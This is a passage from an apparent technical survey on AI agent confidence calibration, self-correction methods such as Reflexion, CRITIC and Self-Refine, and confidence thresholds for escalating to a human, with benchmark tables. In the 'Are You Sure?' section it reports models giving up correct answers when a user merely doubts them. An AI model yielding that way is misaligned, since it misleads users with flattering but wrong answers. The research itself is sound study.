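The agents' forecasts were compared with a baseline that uses only the step number and is fitted to the results of other runs. Besides the ALFWorld games, the test used 300 HotpotQA questions with a limit of six steps each. Lower TC-ECE and higher AUROC are better.

| Model and task | TC-ECE, stated | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number |
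|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number was clearly better on both measures. Llama's forecasts tended to be higher in games it lost than in games it won. On HotpotQA, the differences were too uncertain to show which was better.

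Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model than Qwen2.5-32B, answered more of the same HotpotQA questions correctly (72% against 66%), but its TC-ECE was twice as high, at 0.248. Its forecasts ranked the runs better than the step number did but were much worse calibrated. So a stronger model doesn't necessarily predict its own success better, and whether its forecasts add anything to the step number depends on the task.

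All four combinations of model and task became more overconfident as the runs went on. The table gives the signed gap in percentage points.

| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30 | +83 |

Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 checkpoints. The ALFWorld figures cover the first ten and last ten of the 50 steps.

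Part of the drift occurs because easy tasks end early. The runs still going are mostly going badly, so an agent has to lower its forecast just to stay accurate. Of Qwen2.5-32B's HotpotQA runs, 77% of those that finished in three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached step six. At step six, the agent still forecast a 45% chance of success on average. The difference in success rates between short and long runs also explains why the step number is such a strong baseline.

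Rescaling the forecasts doesn't solve the problem. When Lin and colleagues fitted a single correction to all of Qwen2.5-32B's HotpotQA forecasts, TC-ECE fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the gap at step six grew from 32 points to 41. The same method gave Llama a nearly perfect TC-ECE on ALFWorld by moving almost every forecast to about 11%, the success rate across all checkpoints, which left the forecasts unable to distinguish good runs from bad ones.

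On ALFWorld, both models were underconfident about their current action throughout the game, even late on, when their forecasts for the whole task were far too high. A designer therefore has to test action confidence and task forecasts separately. All the long runs used small models, so it remains unclear how well the best current models forecast a 50-step task.

### Scoring the whole trajectory

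Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, estimate confidence from the token probabilities at every step instead of asking the agent how confident it is. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), summarizes a finished run with 48 numbers. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, how the run begins and ends, and the run's length.

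A logistic model turns the 48 numbers, written as a vector x, into a probability:

confidence = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

The weights w and the constant b are learned from earlier runs with known results. A reduced version keeps only the most useful of the 48 numbers. The table compares it with two simpler methods on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE). ECE is the ordinary expected calibration error.

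| Method | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | GPQA ECE | GPQA AUROC | HLE ECE | HLE AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Token probabilities of the last step, rescaled | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| HTC, reduced version | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

Much of the improvement in calibration on SimpleQA and GPQA came from rescaling, which doesn't require the whole trajectory. On those benchmarks, HTC mainly adds a better ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones. On HLE, it almost eliminated the calibration error but hardly improved the ranking, so its scores reflect that the agent usually fails but give little help in deciding which answers to trust.

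HTC also needs training data from similar tasks. A version trained on SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.070, but its ECE on GPQA was 0.304, three times that of a version trained on GPQA. Training on seven question sets together worked better. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that wasn't in its training data, this general version had an ECE of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a version trained on GAIA, though its ranking was slightly worse.

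*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) separately tested HTC on three open-weight coding models doing Bash, SQL and Python tasks. HTC distinguished successful runs from failed ones better than average token probability did in all nine combinations of model and task. A classifier that read the model's internal activations at each action did better still in eight of the nine. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on SQL, for example, the AUROC was 0.624 for token probability, 0.743 for HTC and 0.842 for the classifier. However, developers can't use such a classifier with closed models, which don't expose their activations.

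Both tests scored runs after they had finished, so the scores could be used to send a doubtful report to a reviewer but not to stop a wrong refund. HTC's most informative features often came from the start and end of a run, and the end isn't available while an agent is still running.

### Training an agent to forecast its result

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the agent itself to make better forecasts during a run. At every step, the model states a confidence c that the task will succeed. When the run ends with a result Y of 1 or 0, each step earns a reward of

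1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is highest when c = p, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating.

Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs from WebShop, ALFWorld and TextWorld, another text game. The table gives the AUROC of several predictors of the final result.

| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
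| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, with the effect of step number and length removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

Before training, the model's confidence was close to chance. Training improved it a lot, but step number and output length alone still did better in both text games, much as in Lin and colleagues' experiments. The last row shows that the model had also learned something beyond its position in the run.

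The same training also made mean token entropy unreliable. Before training, it had predicted success better than stated confidence did. Afterwards, its AUROC was 0.399 on TextWorld and 0.430 on WebShop, because the model had become most certain of its wording on steps that led to failure. A developer who relies on token probabilities therefore has to retest them whenever the model changes.

In a second experiment, the agent learned while playing ALFWorld. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it won about as many games as before. From the first step, it could recognize which games it was likely to lose, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same game. A forecast like this could help a shop decide at the outset whether to give Davis's case to a person, but it would help less in deciding, several steps later, whether the attempt is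 going well enough for the agent to call the return tool.

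## Reflection and self-checks: when a second look helps

When a refund agent's confidence falls below its threshold, checking its own work takes fewer resources than any other response. But a self-check can lead the agent to abandon a correct decision, so it is worth doing only if it fixes more mistakes than it introduces.

Early papers on reflection reported large gains. Later researchers found that many of those gains depended on outside information, above all on telling the model when its answer was wrong.

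### Reflexion: a written lesson after each failure

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had an agent write itself a lesson after each failure and then attempt the same task again. The method runs in a cycle:

1. The actor attempts the task. For household chores, the actor is a ReAct agent.
2. The evaluator judges the attempt. It can be a simple rule, a set of tests, a comparison with the known answer or another model call.
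3. If the attempt failed, the model reads the trajectory and the verdict, then writes a lesson about what went wrong.
4. The lesson goes into a memory, which holds up to three lessons.
5. The environment resets, and the actor tries again with the lessons in its prompt.

The model itself never changes, since everything it learns is text in the prompt.

In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. After searching the drawers, it found a mug on desk 1, beside a lamp. It took the mug but didn't notice the lamp, and went on to desk 2, which had no lamp. There it wrote that it had found a lamp and tried twice to switch it on. The game returned "Nothing happens" both times, and the attempt failed.

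The agent wrote in its lesson that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and finished the task in three actions. The useful part of the lesson was the lamp's location. The advice about the order was a poor diagnosis of the failure, and the agent didn't follow it.

Using GPT-3, the agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld games over 12 rounds of attempts. An agent that retried without lessons from earlier attempts stopped improving after six or seven rounds and ended about 22 points lower. A game counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so these scores aren't comparable with the single-attempt ReAct scores from 2022.

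For programming tasks, GPT-4 wrote its own tests, ran its code against them and reflected on the failures. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set, it fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. The tests seem to explain the difference, because about 16% of the programs that passed them on MBPP were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval.

Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the method on 50 hard problems in Rust, another programming language.

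| Runs its own tests | Writes a lesson | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60 |
| No | Yes | 52 |
| Yes | No | 60 |
| Yes | Yes | 68 |

Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so this is weak evidence, but later experiments support the same conclusion. Without tests, the model couldn't determine whether its program already worked, and it made harmful edits to working programs.

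Reflexion didn't help with everything. On WebShop, the researchers stopped after four rounds because the agent's lessons were unhelpful and its score wasn't improving. The method also needs a task the agent can retry. If an agent sends a customer the wrong refund, the lesson it writes can only help later customers.

### Criticism with and without tools

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes a draft, then criticizes and rewrites it for up to four rounds, without an outside evaluator or a restart. In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The model criticizes the loop as slow and suggests the formula n(n + 1)/2, which it uses in the next draft.

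The method worked well when quality was a matter of style or preference. For replies in a conversation, judges preferred GPT-4's refined version over its first draft 74.6% of the time. On maths problems, GPT-4's score barely moved, from 92.9% to 93.1%. When ChatGPT reviewed its own maths, its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain on maths grew to more than five points.

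*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) lets the model check its work with tools. After answering a question, the model writes a search query to test the answer, reads an extract from the top result, and then confirms or corrects its answer. It can repeat this up to three times. For a maths problem, it writes a program and checks what happens when it runs.

The table gives the percentage of questions that ChatGPT answered exactly right on three sets of 500. AmbigNQ and TriviaQA are collections of factual questions.

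| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Followed by a check without search | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| Followed by a check with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |
| The same, applied only to wrong answers | 69.6 | 80.9 | 44.3 |
| ReAct | 52.0 | 63.7 | 39.1 |

On HotpotQA, almost all of the improvement came from the search. ReAct, which searches before it answers, did nearly as well there, so the new information probably mattered more than the criticism.

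The fourth row shows what the scores would be if the check left right answers alone. They are four to eight points higher, so the check spoiled some right answers even with a search engine to consult. Running code helped less than searching. On GSM8K, checking raised ChatGPT's score from 72.5% to 78.2% when it could run its program and to 77.0% when it couldn't.

### What happens when nobody marks the answers

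In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much the earlier gains depended on knowing which answers were wrong. The model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, and then answers again using that review. In the "protected" condition, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

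The table gives accuracy in percent. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and questions | First answer | Protected | Unprotected, one round | Unprotected, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
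| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Scores rose in every test where the agent learned whether its answer was correct, and in no others. Reflexion's gains on HotpotQA came with this kind of feedback, because the agent learned after each attempt whether its answer matched the reference.

Changing only the wrong answers can raise accuracy even if the new answers are random guesses. On CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% by reviewing its answers. If it had instead replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option, it would have reached about 88% in two rounds.

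Some of the damage probably came from the wording of the review prompt. On GSM8K, the prompt told GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. One question asked how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When it was told to find problems, it wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a wrong answer instead.

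More neutral wording did less harm. Huang and colleagues tried three such prompts on GPT-4 Turbo, which had scored 91.5% on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems. After two rounds of checking, it scored 90%, 90% and 91%. The largest drop was three problems, so the check probably made no difference, but it required four extra model calls per problem.

They also found a simpler explanation for one of Self-Refine's successes, a task in which the model has to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The original prompt didn't make clear that the text must include all of them, and this requirement only became clear in the criticism step. Putting it in the first prompt raised GPT-3.5's coverage of the words from 53.0% to 81.8%. Adding the criticism step then lowered coverage to 75.1%. Designers should therefore try putting a requirement in the original instructions before adding a step to check it.

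Checks should also improve accuracy more than other uses of the same budget. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers to GSM8K problems, they reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per problem. A simple vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

A model could fail at self-correction because it can't find its mistakes or because it can't fix them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake in each. This was easy for people, who needed no special knowledge and agreed almost perfectly on the four kinds of puzzle they marked.

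GPT-4 was the best of five models at locating mistakes in reasoning, but it was right only 52.9% of the time. When asked to check each step separately, models found more of the real mistakes but also reported more mistakes in sound reasoning.

To test whether PaLM 2 could correct its reasoning, the researchers told it where the first mistake was. The model rewrote that step and continued. Depending on the puzzle, this fixed 18–44% of the wrong answers and made 0–11% of the right ones wrong. Going back to a random step fixed only 5–22% of the wrong answers. The model could therefore often correct its reasoning if something else located the mistake.

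An agent's environment sometimes does this job. When a call returns an error, the agent knows which step failed and often why. But an earlier step may have caused the error, as in Yusuf Rossi's two exchanges.

A user's complaint gives a model much less information. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had a simulated user challenge ten models after they answered questions with a fixed set of options. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points.

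The challenges contained no information about the question, but accuracy still fell, by an amount that depended on their wording. "Are you sure?" lowered it by about 8 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by about 23. If Davis objects to a correct refusal, an agent that merely reconsiders may give in for no good reason. It would do better to reread the order and the policy.

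### The arithmetic of fixing and spoiling

These results fit a simple formula. Let p be the agent's accuracy before a check, f the chance that the check fixes a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. Accuracy afterwards is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

Suppose a refund agent makes the right decision 80% of the time, and the check fixes 30% of wrong decisions and spoils 10% of right ones. Accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. The check is three times as likely to fix a wrong decision as to spoil a right one, but right decisions outnumber wrong ones four to one. If the check spoiled only 2% of right decisions, accuracy would rise to 84.4%.

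The check helps only if the gain, (1 − p)f, is larger than the loss, pb. Rearranging this gives

p < f/(f + b)

If a check corrects 30% of wrong answers (f = 0.3) and makes 10% of right answers wrong (b = 0.1), the break-even accuracy is 75%. The check would help an agent that is right 70% of the time but harm one that is right 80% of the time. If both rates stay the same, repeating the check moves accuracy toward 75%. An agent that is right 95% of the time benefits only if f is more than 19 times b.

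The protected tests looked so good because protection sets b to zero, so a check can't do harm. Comparing CRITIC's protected and unprotected scores on TriviaQA implies that, without protection, the check fixed about 30% of wrong answers and spoiled about 8% of right ones. At those rates, a check raises accuracy only if it starts below 79%. ChatGPT started at 72.9%, so it had little to gain, and it ended at 75.1%.

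The formula also explains how models can change their wrong answers more readily than their right ones and still lose accuracy. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4 gave up 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. But about 88% of its initial answers were right, so its accuracy would have dropped by nearly six points even if every wrong answer it gave up had become a right one, and it actually dropped by 6.4 points.

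In a similar case, on puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues' method of going back to the mistake would raise accuracy to 68.6% if it started at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% if it started at 99%. A check that helps one model can therefore lower the accuracy of a better one, so designers should measure f and b again after changing the model.

### Training and newer models

The formula suggests that a model would gain most from learning not to change its right answers. *SCoRe*, the method in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), trains a model on two attempts at each problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the trained model fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training. The rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones fell much further, from 15.8% to 1.4%. Without any outside feedback, the trained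 model's second attempts were 4.4 points more accurate than its first. This shows that the 2023 results weren't a permanent limit on language models.

Training on one set of programming problems also carried over to HumanEval, which wasn't in the training data. There, the second attempt raised the score by 12.2 points.

Prompting alone remains less reliable. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compares three models and finds that the most accurate one fixed the smallest share of its errors. A DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy fixed 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% and a Claude model fixed 29.1%. The paper suggests that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper. The DeepSeek model also made few errors, so its correction rate is uncertain. At a 16.7% correction rate, a check would do more harm than good if it made more than about 1% of the right answers wrong.

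The same experiment supports Tyen and colleagues' point about finding mistakes. When the models had to use their own guesses about where the error was, GPT-3.5 fixed only 15.5% of its errors and Claude 12.8%, so giving a model the wrong location seems to be worse than giving it no location.

Newer prompts are designed to reduce false alarms. The critic in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) must not assume that the answer is right or that it is wrong, and may report an error only if it can identify a specific mistake in fact or logic. It also must not write a new answer. These rules should lower b, though a strict critic may miss more real errors.

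Thinking models can review their work before they answer, which probably leaves less for a separate check to find. Even so, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) reviews the research and still describes self-correction without external feedback as limited. In the formal planning tests on older models, neither Reflexion nor a critic without access to the state helped.

### Comparing what happened with what the agent expected

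An agent can get outside feedback from its own observations if it first writes down what it expects to see. Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, used this to decide when an agent needs to think again. In one call, the model writes up to five actions and the result it expects from each. Software carries out the actions one at a time and compares each observation with the expected result. If they match, the next action runs without another call to the agent's main model. If they don't, the software discards the remaining actions and the model plans again from the latest observation.

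In one example, the agent plans to put a glass cup in an oven and then switch the oven on. It expects the cup to be in the oven after the first action, but the environment reports that the oven isn't open, so the agent stops before switching on an empty oven.

To compare an expectation with an observation in text, the software uses a small model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that similar meanings get similar numbers. A similarity below 0.6 counts as a mismatch. Two people labelled 300 such pairs from each environment, and the software's results matched their labels almost perfectly on text. A larger model compares images, and it was less accurate.

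Some actions, such as looking inside a drawer, have no predictable result. The software lets these run without a check but then discards any later action in the batch that would change something, because the model chose that action before it had the result.

The table compares the method with ReAct and with an agent that runs its batches without checking them. Scores are out of 100, and tokens are weighted by price. ScienceWorld is a text game about science experiments, and EB-Habitat is a set of household tasks with images.

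| Environment | ReAct score | Unchecked score | Checked score | Unchecked tokens, relative to ReAct | Checked tokens, relative to ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 88.8 | 83.6 | 88.6 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| ScienceWorld | 89.4 | 82.6 | 88.9 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| EB-Habitat | 66.9 | 56.6 | 67.8 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

The check recovers the accuracy that batching loses, at roughly two-thirds of ReAct's cost. It doesn't make the agent more accurate than ReAct, which already reads every observation before acting. Replanning only after an explicit error message scored about four to five points lower in the two comparisons that tested it, so some important surprises weren't reported as errors.

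Zhu and colleagues point out that a matching observation doesn't show that the plan is sound, and that the check can't prevent an irreversible mistake. Rossi's first exchange went through as the agent expected. The agent makes the comparison after each action, so the check could have stopped it only after the second exchange had failed.

### Reflecting only when confidence is low

If checking every decision turns too many right ones into wrong ones, an agent could check only those it is unsure about. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a ReAct agent. At every step, the agent writes an action, its confidence from 0 to 1, and an explanation of its concerns. If the confidence is at least 0.85, the action runs. Otherwise, the agent gets its concerns back with a request for a better action.

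The agent then writes three new proposals and can revise each up to three times. The software scores each distinct action by adding the confidences of the proposals that chose it and dividing by three. If two proposals say to search a shelf, with confidences of 0.85 and 0.80, and one says to examine the desk again with 0.90, the shelf scores 0.55 and the desk 0.30. The shelf wins because the score depends on how many proposals agree as well as how confident they are.

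In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a bowl under a desk lamp. It found the bowl on a desk, but no lamp. After looking around the desk several times, it proposed another look, with a confidence of 0.80, but noted that this was unlikely to help because it still hadn't seen a lamp. After reflection, it chose to search a shelf instead. It later found the lamp on a dresser and finished in ten actions. Plain ReAct spent the whole game picking up the bowl, examining it and putting it down. A rule against repeating actions could also have caught that loop, but it wouldn't have shown that the missing lamp was the problem.

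The table gives success rates in percent on 140 tasks from each environment.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.6 | 29.3 |
| Reflexion, on the third attempt | 67.9 | 30.7 |
| A check at every step | 66.4 | 33.4 |
| A vote among six samples at every step | 69.5 | 37.1 |
| Concerns kept in the context, no reflection | 65.7 | 31.4 |
| Reflection when confidence is low | 72.9 | 38.6 |
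| Both | 74.3 | 42.9 |

Reflecting only on doubtful steps worked better than checking every step. But the version that did this also sampled three proposals and used the agent's stated concerns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reflecting selectively. The vote is a stronger baseline, and the full method beat it by about seven or eight tasks in each environment, which could be chance.

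On ALFWorld, both ReAct and the full method solved 60.0% of the games, and both failed 22.1%. Only the full method solved another 14.3%, and only ReAct solved the remaining 3.6%. In the formula, f is therefore about 0.39 and b about 0.06. Some of these changes would occur between any two runs, so they aren't all due to reflection. In one game lost because of reflection, the agent correctly identified a pen, then began to suspect it was a pencil and looked in a drawer until it ran out of steps.

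### The cost of the trigger

A separate ALFWorld test, in which the agent could see its full history, shows how the threshold affects cost.

| Threshold | Games won (%) | Steps that triggered reflection (%) | Number of reflections | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 87.1 | 35.2 | 1,013 | 2,880 |
| 0.85 | 87.9 | 35.5 | 1,000 | 2,814 |
| 0.90 | 92.1 | 77.3 | 2,097 | 2,717 |
| 0.95 | 90.0 | 82.8 | 2,201 | 2,661 |

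The fourth column almost certainly counts reflections, although the paper labels it as total model calls. Every step needs at least one call, but the figures closely match the number of triggered steps. Each reflection involves several calls, so the actual number of calls is higher than the column shows.

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 doubled the number of reflections, because the agent rated so many steps between those two values. The agent also won about six more games. But it was now reflecting on more than three-quarters of its steps, rather than only on the doubtful ones.

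Zhang and colleagues estimate that the method uses about 1.4 times as many tokens per game as ReAct, but argue that it uses fewer per success because it succeeds more often. In their main ALFWorld results, however, the success rate rises only from 63.6% to 74.3%, so each success takes about 20% more tokens (1.4 × 63.6/74.3 ≈ 1.2). The extra tokens may still be worthwhile if a failure means a wrong refund.

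The trigger also depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty, but the small models in Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld tests were often confident in their first wrong action. Zhang and colleagues used larger models and acknowledge that stated confidence works less well in small ones.

Reflection makes the agent's later confidence harder to trust. In the threshold test, confidence rose after at least 91% of reflections, and it often rose more in games that the agent went on to lose. In those games, reflection had led the agent to a plausible plan that didn't work. If a refund agent is unsure, reflects and then reports 90% confidence, the increase alone is a poor reason to cancel an escalation, and a new fact from the order record or the policy would be a better one.

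## When to call a human: thresholds from error guarantees and from costs

An agent that reports its confidence still needs a threshold to decide whether, for example, 70% is enough to issue a refund. A designer can set the threshold from the share of mistakes the shop will accept, or by comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of a person's time. Both calculations usually assume that the person will answer correctly.

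### Which bowl goes in the microwave?

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) started from an acceptable error rate. Their system, KnowNo, plans for a robot in an office kitchen. Someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, and one is metal.

KnowNo turns the next step into a multiple-choice question. A language model (Google's PaLM 2 in most of the tests) writes four options, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The software then prompts the model for the letter of the correct option, and the probability of each letter is that option's score. Because every answer is one letter long, a wordy option isn't at a disadvantage, as it would be if the model scored whole sentences. When Ren and colleagues tried scoring whole sentences, the robot had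 to ask for help more often to meet the same target.

KnowNo discards every option with a score below a cut-off and acts only if exactly one remains. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks the right one or stops the robot if none is right. Suppose the cut-off is 0.25 and the five options score 0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and almost 0. Two options remain, so the robot asks.

### Finding the cut-off

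The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers:

1. Collect N scenarios of the kind the robot will meet, and have a person mark the right option in each. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about an hour and a half to label.
2. For each scenario, compute κ = 1 − (the score of the right option). A high κ means that the model gave the right option little credit.
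3. Choose an acceptable failure rate ε. Sort the values of κ from smallest to largest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q̂.
4. Set the cut-off at 1 − q̂.

With 400 scenarios and a failure rate of 15%, the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If the 341st value is 0.75, the cut-off is 0.25.

This works on a new scenario if it comes from the same source as the other 400 and all 401 are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new scenario's κ is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than q̂ is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. The options above the cut-off therefore include the right one at least 85% of the time, however badly the model's scores match real probabilities.

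An unlucky set of 400 scenarios could still produce a cut-off that is too high. Ren and colleagues allowed for this by calibrating to a slightly stricter target, so that the 85% holds for about 99 in every 100 calibration sets they might have drawn.

The rule depends on the scores of the rival options as well as the best one. With a cut-off of 0.25, a robot with scores of 0.70 and 0.30 asks for help, while a robot with scores of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 goes ahead. If those scores were true probabilities, the second robot would be wrong 60% of the time. The guarantee allows this because it applies to the average over all scenarios, not to each one.

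### How often the robots asked

In a simulator, a robot arm followed vague instructions to move blocks and bowls, with a target success rate of 85%. Overall, KnowNo came closer to the target than any of the other methods tested, including asking the model whether it was certain. KnowNo asked for help in 18% of trials when the instruction used an unusual name for an object, 69% when the instruction was vague about position, and 79% when it was vague about number.

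Ren and colleagues also tested two real robots, one that sorted three toy foods according to a simulated person's tastes and one that did chores in the kitchen. The table compares KnowNo with a simpler method that keeps adding the highest-scoring options until their total score passes a set level. The researchers tuned that level so both methods would choose the right plan equally often. All figures are percentages of trials.

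| Robot and method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75 | 76 | 74 | 92 |
| Sorting, simpler method | – | 76 | 72 | 100 |
| Sorting, no help | – | 41 | 38 | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85 | 87 | 76 | 67 |
| Kitchen, simpler method | – | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| Kitchen, no help | – | 62 | 51 | 0 |

KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right plan, but it often asked for human help. Many of these requests were unavoidable. The sorting robot's prompt listed only some of the person's preferences, so the robot could not know whether they liked pizza.

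In the kitchen, the robot completed 76% of its tasks, well short of 85%, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee covers only the choice of action. It also assumes that the text describing the scene is accurate, so it does not hold if the robot mistakes the metal bowl for plastic.

KnowNo compensates for a weaker language model by asking people for help more often. In a test without the physical robot, it still chose the right plan 87% of the time with GPT-3.5, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM 2. GPT-3.5 tended to favor options D and E over A and B, which distorted its scores.

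Stricter targets also make the planner ask for help more often, because they lower the cut-off and leave more options above it. To counter this, *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) recalculated the cut-off at intervals during training and penalized the planner whenever a wrong option stayed above it alongside the right one. Planners trained this way asked for help less often than planners trained in other ways, and calibrating them as usual after training kept the guarantee.

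### Why the guarantee weakens

A guarantee for each step gives little assurance over a long task. Lin and colleagues point out that without a model of how the steps depend on one another, their risks have to be added. A task of ten steps with a 5% risk each could then fail half the time.

Ren and colleagues avoided this by calibrating on whole tasks. They gave each task the score of its lowest-scoring correct option, so a cut-off that keeps this option also keeps the other correct ones. The guarantee covers the full sequence even though each step depends on the last. Labelling 400 tasks took about four hours.

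The method suits a robot with three foods to sort. But a refund agent may exchange dozens of messages with a customer, and there is no short list of correct conversations to calibrate on. The agent's earlier decisions also affect which situations it faces later, and nobody may know whether a step was right until the task ends. Lin and colleagues conclude that standard conformal methods don't directly cover such trajectories.

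Conditions also change between tasks. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several reasons to doubt exchangeability once a system is in use: users adapt to its earlier answers, the sources it searches change, and developers update the model. Some statistical methods readjust as new results arrive, but they need a steady supply of cases with known answers.

A change in the mix of cases can lower the success rate below its calibrated level, even if the agent and the policy stay the same. Suppose a shop calibrates its agent's cut-off to an average success rate of 85%, with 95% on ordinary returns, which make up four-fifths of cases, and 45% on returned gifts. If gifts rise to half of all cases in January, the average falls to 70%.

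An error rate also treats all errors alike, so putting a can of Coke in the wrong drawer counts as much as microwaving a metal bowl.

### A threshold from costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, set the threshold by comparing costs. Let p be the chance that the agent's decision is right, c_w the cost of a wrong decision, and c_ℓ the cost of a person's time. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w, since a right decision costs nothing. Escalating costs c_ℓ. The agent should therefore escalate when c_ℓ < (1 − p)c_w, which rearranges to

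p < 1 − c_ℓ/c_w

If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 75%. An agent that is 70% sure should escalate, because the expected cost of acting is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 times the cost of asking. At 80%, the expected cost of acting is only 0.8 times the cost of asking, so the agent should act.

The rule goes back to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. It explains why a shop might want a person to approve a large refund even when the agent is 99% sure. If a review costs $5 and a wrong refund costs $1,000, the threshold is 99.5%.

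When errors cost little relative to human review, the confidence threshold for escalation is low instead. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which covers content moderation, puts the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error, which implies escalating only when confidence is below 36%. A calibrated model answering a yes-or-no question would therefore never escalate, because it is always at least 50% sure of the answer it prefers.

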